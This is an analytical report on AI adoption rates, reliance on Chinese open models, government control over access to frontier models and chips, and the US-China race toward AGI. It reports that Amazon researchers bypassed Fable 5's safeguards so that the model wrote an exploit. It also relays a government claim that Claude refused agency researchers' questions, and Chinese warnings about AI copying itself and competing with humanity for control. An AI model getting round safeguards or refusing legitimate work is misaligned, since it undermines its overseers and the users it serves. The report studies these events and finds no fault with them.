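China's AI adoption rate in late 2025 was 16.3 percent according to Microsoft and 42.8 percent according to the Chinese government. The government's figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC). Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports that CNNIC counted 602 million users in December 2025. Six months earlier, CNNIC had counted 515 million, or 36.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025).

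The official count of 602 million users is nearly four times the roughly 160 million implied by Microsoft's rate, a larger gap than the percentages suggest. If 602 million users make up 42.8 percent, CNNIC must be dividing by China's whole population of 1.4 billion, including children and pensioners. Microsoft divides by people aged 15 to 64, of whom China has a little under a billion.

Microsoft's figure is probably too low, because the company has limited data from China and doesn't count AI inside other software. CNNIC lists search engines, office assistants and smart devices among the main uses. But CNNIC is a state body reporting on a technology its government promotes, and a survey may count people who have tried AI only once or twice.

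The uncertainty about China also affects the comparison between the Global North and South. If China really had about 440 million more users than Microsoft's rate implies, the South's rate for late 2025 would rise from 14 percent to near the North's 24.7 percent. A similar survey in the North might find more users there too, so the gap could still be real. But its size depends heavily on China, where Microsoft has only partial data.

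American developers can reach few of these people, whichever count is right. China Daily (2025) reported that more than 90 percent of users in the CNNIC survey named a domestic model as their first choice. Chinese developers therefore compete mostly with each other for a very large home market.

### Where DeepSeek has spread

DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and publishes its models' weights. Microsoft estimates that in late 2025 DeepSeek held 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Its use remained low in North America and Europe, and was minimal in Israel and South Korea, where people already had services that suited them.

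Some of DeepSeek's large market shares are in small markets. Microsoft estimates that only 8 percent of working-age Russians used generative AI, so if market share means share of users, DeepSeek reached between 3 and 4 percent of working-age Russians. The same calculation gives about 5 percent for Belarus and 3 percent for Cuba. Microsoft's estimate of DeepSeek's share in China, 89 percent, is hard to believe, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also run popular chatbots there. It probably reflects which services and devices Microsoft can track.

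DeepSeek's chatbot had the advantage of being free and not requiring a credit card. Huawei and other Chinese companies also promoted it in Africa through partnerships and telecom services, according to a Bloomberg report that Microsoft cites. In countries such as Russia and Cuba, DeepSeek faced weaker competition because American services were restricted. Microsoft concludes that access and availability shape adoption as much as a model's quality does.

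Microsoft also credits DeepSeek's open weights for its spread, but people don't need those to use the chatbot, which runs on servers that DeepSeek controls. A bank in Nairobi that ran the weights on its own machines wouldn't depend on those servers, and Microsoft's figures wouldn't include it. So the best data on DeepSeek's spread cover the use that gives the company more control, and leave out much of the use that open weights make possible.

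Xinhua's download figure for Chinese models covers the weights, but downloads are weak evidence of use. An automated system may download the same file each time it starts, adding thousands of downloads without adding any users. Small models are also easier to download for a quick test than the much larger ones that compete with the leading American models.

American projects still attract the most engagement on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, with 30 million "stars" in total, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1 Research and Development* (2026). But a star is little more than a bookmark, and a running total favors older projects. To compare influence properly, researchers would need to know how much text each model processes for customers, including on private servers. The owners of those servers have little reason to publish that number.

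### National models on foreign foundations

Some governments want "sovereign AI", meaning AI that their own country controls. They may want a model that handles the national language well, keeps sensitive data at home and still works if a foreign supplier withdraws. Few can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, so developers often start with someone else's open weights and train them further.

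Several Japanese and Singaporean models are built on Chinese ones. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received money from the Japanese government's AI program, Geniac, was Japan's largest model when it launched in March. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes how its configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese lab Abeja used Alibaba's Qwen to build another Geniac-funded model, as did the developers of Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion.

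These cases are better evidence of reliance than download counts, because they connect a Chinese model to a particular product. They also show that reliance isn't limited to poor countries or countries friendly to China, since Japan is an American ally. But three examples don't show how common the practice is or how many people use the finished models.

Japan and Singapore do gain some independence this way, because they have copies of the weights that DeepSeek and Alibaba can't take back or switch off. Heute adds that open-weight models can be easier to adapt to a particular language. But the copies will become outdated, and the countries will probably want the next version. Homeland Security Newswire argues that this gives China leverage, because the government could influence when its companies publish weights and on what terms. China's planning ministry has already tied open-source sharing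 to compliance systems, and its standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. China's leverage would be weak if an American or European developer offered an open model of similar quality.

A base model could also carry political influence. Developers in Singapore might train Sea-Lion to write excellent Malay but leave Qwen's answers about Taiwan unchanged. Usage data can't show whether this happens. Researchers could test for it by asking the original model, the national model built on it and an American model the same political questions in several languages. They would need to run the weights on their own machines, because a hosted chatbot may block answers that the underlying model would give.

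Smaller states also depend on imported hardware. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country. This count doesn't measure computing power, but it suggests that much of the world's AI could run there. A government with its own model may still have to buy foreign chips to run it, or rent them from a foreign cloud company.

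High use of AI does not show that a country has sovereignty over it. If three quarters of a country's adults relied on ChatGPT and Copilot, the country would rank at the top of Microsoft's table, but it would also be badly exposed if the suppliers raised prices or withdrew.

### Firms that depend on other firms

Rich companies also worry about depending on others for AI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and sells its models to customers, but the two now compete in some areas. *AI战略或将转向，报道：中国AI崛起下，微软考虑支持“开放权重”AI模型*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called reliance on outside suppliers unsustainable for a company worth trillions of dollars. In July he said Microsoft might publish the weights of some of its own models. The article links this to the growing popularity of Chinese models among American users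 but gives no figures for it, so his statement is at most indirect evidence that Chinese models have taken business from American ones.

Microsoft's position also shows why the number of people using a model is a poor measure of which firms gain. Revenue from Azure, its cloud business, grew by more than 40 percent in the quarter it reported that month. Azure rents out computing power for many purposes besides AI, but it can earn money from AI whether a customer picks a model from Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Suleyman intends to keep offering all three. DeepSeek, by contrast, has many users who pay it nothing. It may gain from their loyalty or their data, but a free user brings it much less money than a Korean ChatGPT subscriber brings OpenAI.

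Cloud companies also influence who gets scarce computing power. Microsoft, for example, has to divide its chips between its own research team and partners such as OpenAI. A developer with a very popular model can therefore still depend on a rival for the machines that run it.

### From use to productivity and political influence

In mid-2026, 33.3 percent of working-age people in Hungary used generative AI, compared with 33.0 percent in the United States. This is weak evidence that Hungary was gaining more from it. Microsoft itself cautions that a high rate doesn't show higher productivity, better business decisions or economic growth, according to *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026) in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság.

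Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 4 Economy* (2026) lists productivity gains from AI of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output. Gains were smaller in work that needed deeper reasoning, and workers who rely heavily on AI might develop skills more slowly. These figures measure particular tasks, so a 15 percent gain in customer support doesn't make a whole company or country 15 percent more productive.

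The effects should appear first in software. Developers uploaded changes to their code 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78 percent more than a year earlier, and started 45 percent more new projects. Code contributions associated with AI agents rose much faster, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. These numbers don't measure the software's quality or the demand for it. The contribution count also rises when an agent makes ten small corrections where a person would have made one large one.

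Microsoft notes that employment of American software developers rose by 8.5 percent in 2025, to about 2.2 million, and suggests that cheaper software may have increased demand for it. By March 2026, year-over-year growth had slowed to about 4 percent. Both figures are consistent with Microsoft's explanation and with several others, and the company says it is too early to know the full effect on jobs.

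How employers organize work may matter more than how many people have tried a chatbot. Microsoft surveyed 20,000 workers in ten countries who use AI and asked how much difference it made. Their answers were more than twice as strongly associated with company culture, support from managers and how firms developed talent as with individual attitudes and behavior. The workers judged the effect themselves, and the survey left out people who don't use AI, but the results fit Ding's emphasis on skills and institutions. Goron reports in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* that only 40 percent of respondents in Ireland, which ranks third in the world for AI use, said they had received enough training or guidance.

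Evidence about dependence is even thinner. To measure dependence, researchers would have to find out how hard it would be for a country's businesses and ministries to change suppliers. A student who uses DeepSeek for homework can switch to another free chatbot in a minute, but a tax office that has rebuilt its procedures around one model might need years. Microsoft's count may not include the tax office, and if it does, it gives both users equal weight.

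The link to diplomatic influence is also unproven. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese-backed body headquartered in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire argues that it gives China an institution for spreading its open models abroad. Some signatories may have joined because they already use Chinese AI, but others may have hoped for investment or wanted to please Beijing. DeepSeek's largest market shares outside China are in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. All three governments were on good terms with China long before the chatbot existed, so political alignment may have led to the use of Chinese AI there rather than the reverse.

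## Cases in which firms and governments controlled access to models and chips

A supplier's leverage is clearest when it refuses a customer. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its strongest model from most of the world. The US government then ordered the company to block foreigners from using two models, and Anthropic had to take both offline for everyone. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after they failed to agree on terms of use. The US government has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

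These cases became news because somebody lost access, so they leave out customers who gave in before anyone threatened them. Most of them also involve one company and one government, so they are weak evidence about how Beijing, for example, would treat foreign users of a closed Chinese model.

### Who received Mythos and Astra's full cyber functions

Claude Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which can help people repair programs or break into them. When Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026, it gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software before attackers have similar tools. The roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, choosing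 those whose code so many people rely on that a successful attack could be catastrophic. ComplexDiscovery, a trade site, lists France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries reported to have members.

EU institutions at first had no access to Anthropic's model Mythos, even though it had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access, and European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press for it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* (2026). They had to persuade Anthropic because the EU's AI Act doesn't let them compel an American company to share a model with regulators.

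In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides argued for months over the type and scope of access, and American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use.

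Anthropic could refuse because no other available model was as good at this work and no law required it to share. But in June it predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Mistral and the French bank BNP Paribas began developing a European alternative during the standoff. An unfinished model was of little use to banks that needed to find their security holes immediately, however, so the EU's best option was still to lobby Anthropic.

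OpenAI also restricted a model's most dangerous functions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's power, like Anthropic's, comes from controlling its model's weights. Having two capable suppliers should reduce the power of each, since an organization that one company turns down can apply to the other. Foreign governments benefit less from this because both companies are American and the US government can restrict them together.

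### Why Fable 5 was offline for 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was open to the public, as its successor is now, but only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees.

The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if the person is in the United States. The letter invoked a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real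 time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause of the order. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several security flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), on the day of the order, that applying such a standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier models.

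Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order to Congress. S&P Global reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the disagreement was over how much leakage the government should tolerate. But most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down the flaw.

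The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30, 18 days after the order, his department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old classifier did.

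Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic says its commitments include giving officials earlier access to powerful models, telling them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and setting aside computing power for government research. It had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to some of this without the restrictions.

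The government based its power on a disputed reading of the law. Its order treated access to an AI model much like the transfer of technical knowledge, and Tech Policy Press notes that existing law may not clearly support this. Anthropic complied, then negotiated. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

Rival suppliers could not lift the order, and they made the suspension more expensive for Anthropic because its customers could go elsewhere. Critics quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) said the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time. The alternatives reduced the effect on customers. Anthropic's older models stayed online, and if Anthropic's tests were accurate, foreigners could have used Kimi for help with the tasks in Amazon's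 report.

The order also cut off American businesses, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. It might not have that reason next time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a government could cut off foreigners alone, with much less harm to its own economy.

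Like Anthropic, OpenAI came under pressure that month. The White House asked it to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

Britain's AI Security Institute has voluntary agreements with developers to test frontier models before release. It was among the first organizations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1. Its director told a parliamentary committee in September that it had still been able to test GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

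The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. British officials played down the effect, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and their AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a change. The White House reversed its position in October, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph.

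Washington had issued a formal order in June, but this time it made only a request, which Anthropic appears to have followed. The company may have remembered what happened to Fable, though it might also have wanted to limit foreign access to its newest hacking tool. Britain had no law it could use to demand the models and no comparable models of its own to test. Its expertise and close relationship with the United States were apparently enough to restore access within weeks. A country that Washington trusted less might have waited much longer.

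Narayan said that a country that depends on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He also argued that Britain should develop more of its own technology.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The two sides later negotiated over how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

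After the talks failed, the secretary of war barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain on March 3, 2026, under two separate laws, which affected contractors as well as the department's own staff. Anthropic argued in court that the decision was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the Constitution. The department replied that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. As evidence, the government said that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

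The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, and Anthropic won under one and lost under the other. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. On August 27, a federal court in California permanently blocked the designation, ruling that the department had misused this law. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

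The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. It decided that the government didn't need to prove bad intent. It also decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's public statements (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

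The second designation was still in force on November 13, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged the ruling. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from defense work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and they can still use Claude in other work.

Each side had some power over the other. Anthropic could write limits into its contracts and train Claude to refuse certain tasks. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any developer. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government might now use the law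 against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

The department's power rested partly on law and partly on its ability to do without Claude. It gave itself until September 30, nearly seven months after the designation, to end all its work with Anthropic, so replacing Claude was evidently possible but would take time. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, excluding it would have hurt the department far more. Competition weakened the company's ability to limit military use, because a rival willing to accept "all lawful purposes" could replace it. Anthropic could keep selling to other customers, whereas a developer with no other large buyer might have had to give in.

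### Chip controls and the H200 decision

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced AI chips. Some commentators at the time described the policy as "choking off" China's AI development, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). American law is effective here because American companies design the best AI chips. Chinese developers can buy from Huawei instead, but they mostly get less capable hardware.

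President Trump loosened the policy by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Janet Egan and James Sanders argue in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) that selling H200s and other advanced chips threatens a key advantage of American AI developers, since their Chinese rivals have had to train on weaker hardware. Supporters of such sales usually argue that they keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers and take business from Huawei. A government that shares in the proceeds also has a financial reason to keep approving sales, whatever their effect on security.

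China has several ways around a refusal. It can make more of its own chips, so Egan and Michelle Nie recommend controlling the equipment that chip factories need. In their view, this would limit China's production for years, while chip controls limit what it can acquire today. Chinese developers can also send an American model large numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. CNAS calls this "adversarial distillation" when done without permission, and considers it one response to the chip shortage. Developers can't do this with a model they can't access, so limiting Mythos to vetted customers may protect an American lead as well as everyone else's software.

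It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy as many chips as they wanted. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the controls are losing their effect, because the American lead in frontier models has shrunk from over a year to two or three months. But Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions in July, which suggests that computing power still limits Chinese firms, though a sudden rush of customers could overwhelm an American company too.

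### Chips for the Gulf states

The Gulf states have obtained advanced chips by accepting American conditions. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. According to the US Commerce Department, American companies would operate the data centers. The Emirates promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to tighten their rules against passing American technology to others.

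The chips needed separate approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department said the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

The US government's power again came from export law and the lack of an equally good substitute for Nvidia's chips. The Gulf states had more to bargain with than the EU had over Mythos, since they could offer money, land and energy for data centers. They could also threaten to buy from Huawei, although its hardware was weaker.

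Chips are harder to take back than access to a model. Anthropic could switch Fable off worldwide in an evening, but once Nvidia's chips are in Abu Dhabi, the US government can mainly threaten to block the next shipment. Because American companies are required to run the data centers, the government can also give orders to the operators.

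## Whether governments are racing to AGI, and how close the developers are

American executives and officials often argue that they can't slow down because China would overtake them. The strength of that argument depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are and partly on what the Chinese government wants. A government may have no plan to build AGI even if its country's developers are close to the best models, or it may want AGI badly while they are still years away from building it.

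### How far behind Chinese developers are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models months behind the best American ones. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April that the lag was "several months or more" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He sees a clear American lead in math, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told The Wall Street Journal in September that they trailed by months or more, according to the newspaper's report in Mint (2026). The research group Epoch AI also estimates a lead of months. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief gives an estimate at the low end, two or three months.

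Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between US and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2025. In late November 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28 percent below Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index (47 against 65). The larger figure doesn't mean that China fell that much further behind, because the two come from different tests, and neither measures how many months behind China is.

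Researchers can express the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Suppose the best American model scores 60, the best Chinese model scores 50, and an American model first scored 50 five months ago, so the lag is five months. If American scores had risen twice as fast, the same ten-point gap would be a lag of two and a half months. So when progress speeds up, the gap in points can widen while the lag stays the same.

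Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy. If one model improves from 90 to 99 percent and another from 80 to 97, the gap shrinks from ten points to two, even though the weaker model goes from making twice as many mistakes as the stronger one to making three times as many.

Testers can compare only the models they have access to, which may leave out restricted ones such as Mythos. A ranking of public models therefore probably makes China look closer to the United States than it is, unless Chinese developers are withholding models to the same extent.

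Which country appears to be ahead also depends on whether one compares the best models or the whole field. An opinion column by Thorbecke describes an October ranking by OpenCompass, which tests reasoning, knowledge, math and coding. American firms held the top places, but only four of them made the top 20, compared with ten Chinese firms. The top places matter most if the first AGI will decide everything, but if Ding's theory of diffusion is right, having ten competent suppliers may be worth more than having one excellent one.

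Chinese developers don't all think they are catching up. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He proposed judging developers by how much intelligence they gain per unit of resources, which would suit a company short of chips. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said at the same meeting that once someone has proved a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within a few months, but that too few people will take very risky bets, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). If he is right, a short lag shows how quickly China can follow but doesn't show that it can lead.

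One recent case can be used to check these estimates. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, and Z.ai said in August that it had matched the technology. That would be a lag of about four months, but the claim is Z.ai's own and mainly concerns one skill, finding security flaws.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is hard to separate from the gap between the US and China, because the best closed models are American and most of the best open ones are Chinese. The 18-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro reflects both differences. Testers could separate them by comparing closed and open models from the same country, such as Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max and the open Kimi. The gap between closed and open models matters in itself because it is roughly how long a few suppliers can control a capability before anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

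Leads among firms seem to be short. Amar Ujala counted 44 launches by four American firms in 2026, or about one a week. Most launches don't produce a new leader, so this is only a rough upper limit on how often the lead changed among the four. The leading open models have changed too. Chan notes that Alibaba's Qwen has become more popular than Meta's Llama, once the industry standard, and by November the strongest Chinese open-weight model came from Moonshot instead. A lead of a few weeks can bring a firm customers, but it brings lasting power only if the firm can use that time to extend its lead.

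### How the compute is divided

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in model quality. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. Cluster performance measures how effectively groups of GPUs, the chips used to train and run models, work together.

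These shares are a year and a half old, but spending since then has not favored China. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Chan thinks China stays within months of the leader with a fifth of the compute mainly because its developers have had to get more out of each chip. They rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model processes each fragment of text. They also compress models by storing the weights as less precise numbers (quantization), which can make a model worse if taken too far. Some also train on American models' answers. Chan thinks this copying is serious but can't explain all of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories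 also publish genuine innovations that American researchers recognize.

National shares of compute may also understate what Chinese developers can use, since some get smuggled chips or rent computing power abroad. They also don't separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

China is trying to make up the difference with its own chips, which took nearly 41 percent of its domestic market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they pass each wafer through older machines several times. This raises the cost and ruins more chips. Chan expects export controls to slow China in the near term but perhaps speed up its chip industry in the longer term, because they have pushed the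 government and companies to build a supply chain without American parts.

China also has an advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers increasingly complain that they can't get enough power for their data centers. If China solved its chip problem, it could probably power new data centers faster than the United States could.

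The two leaders already have more compute than most other countries can match. Segal thinks the gap could grow if frontier models keep requiring enormous amounts of power and money and can also help improve themselves. In that case, Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states might never catch up.

### What Chinese policy documents show

Chan told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI". They want to use AI to improve many existing industries and services. The government's AI Plus initiative, for example, promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and public services. By 2030, Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). These aims reflect a view of AI as something like electricity, which American Affairs calls perhaps the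 most influential view in China.

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Chan argues that government policy and a shortage of resources have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. They try to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put them into robots, cars and drones. China is also trying to make its own chips, and Chan compares this effort, but not its AI research, to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. The Wire China likewise reports no signs of major investment in such a project for AGI.

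If this is right, the United States could win a race to AGI that China hadn't entered and still lose other races to China. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests between the two countries, including bringing AI into the economy, bringing it into national security organizations, and shaping the technology the rest of the world uses.

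Johnson (2025) disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argues that AGI is a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralized technology planning, and that success would let the party control how such systems are aligned, used and exported. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The institute shows that the state funds some AGI research, but establishing that AGI is a top priority would require comparing its budget with spending on robots, chips and AI Plus.

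Part of the disagreement is over the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI. It usually has that more modest meaning, according to Digi24's *Planul lui Xi Jinping de a învinge America la capitolul Inteligență Artificială*, a Romanian account of an article in The Economist. A Beijing city policy has the term in its title, but the newsletter High Capacity found little in it that differed from ordinary support for AI. A researcher who counts mentions of the term in Chinese documents could therefore greatly overestimate China's ambition to build AGI.

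But the ambiguity is shrinking. In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (Qian, 2026, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*). The plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose models, so the term here almost certainly means AGI in something like the American sense. Still, the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and "explore" is weak language compared with the "extraordinary measures" the plan calls for on chips. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will transform everything.

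Jacob Stokes reaches a similar position in his CNAS report. He considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all of them. He thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but might never reach the top. This answer is less satisfying than Chan's or Johnson's, but it fits the evidence better. The plan's wording makes it hard to accept Chan's flat statement that AGI isn't the goal, but the plan gives AGI so little space that Johnson's claim is also hard to accept.

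### The *Qiushi* article and official fears about AI

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The post cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In spring 2025 the journal had described AGI as a tool for promoting human understanding and changing the world.

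The warning is less of a break than this contrast suggests, because Chinese officials have evidently taken the risk of losing control of AI seriously for some time. Mint reports that China's internet regulator wrote in its 2025 safety framework that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always be under human control.

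It is harder to tell what they will do about it. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. In September the foreign ministry described American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and a senior official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. A government that fears an intelligence explosion has reason both to seek an agreement to prevent one and to make sure that a rival doesn't reach one first.

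### Self-improving AI in Chinese laboratories

Chinese company leaders are more open about AGI than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made AGI his company's mission, and Z.ai and several others have also named it as their goal. In July 2026 Tang told Z.ai's employees that the company would spend two years on the "Touch High Project", building AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, while Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) had already described the same goal as a contest between China and the United States by June.

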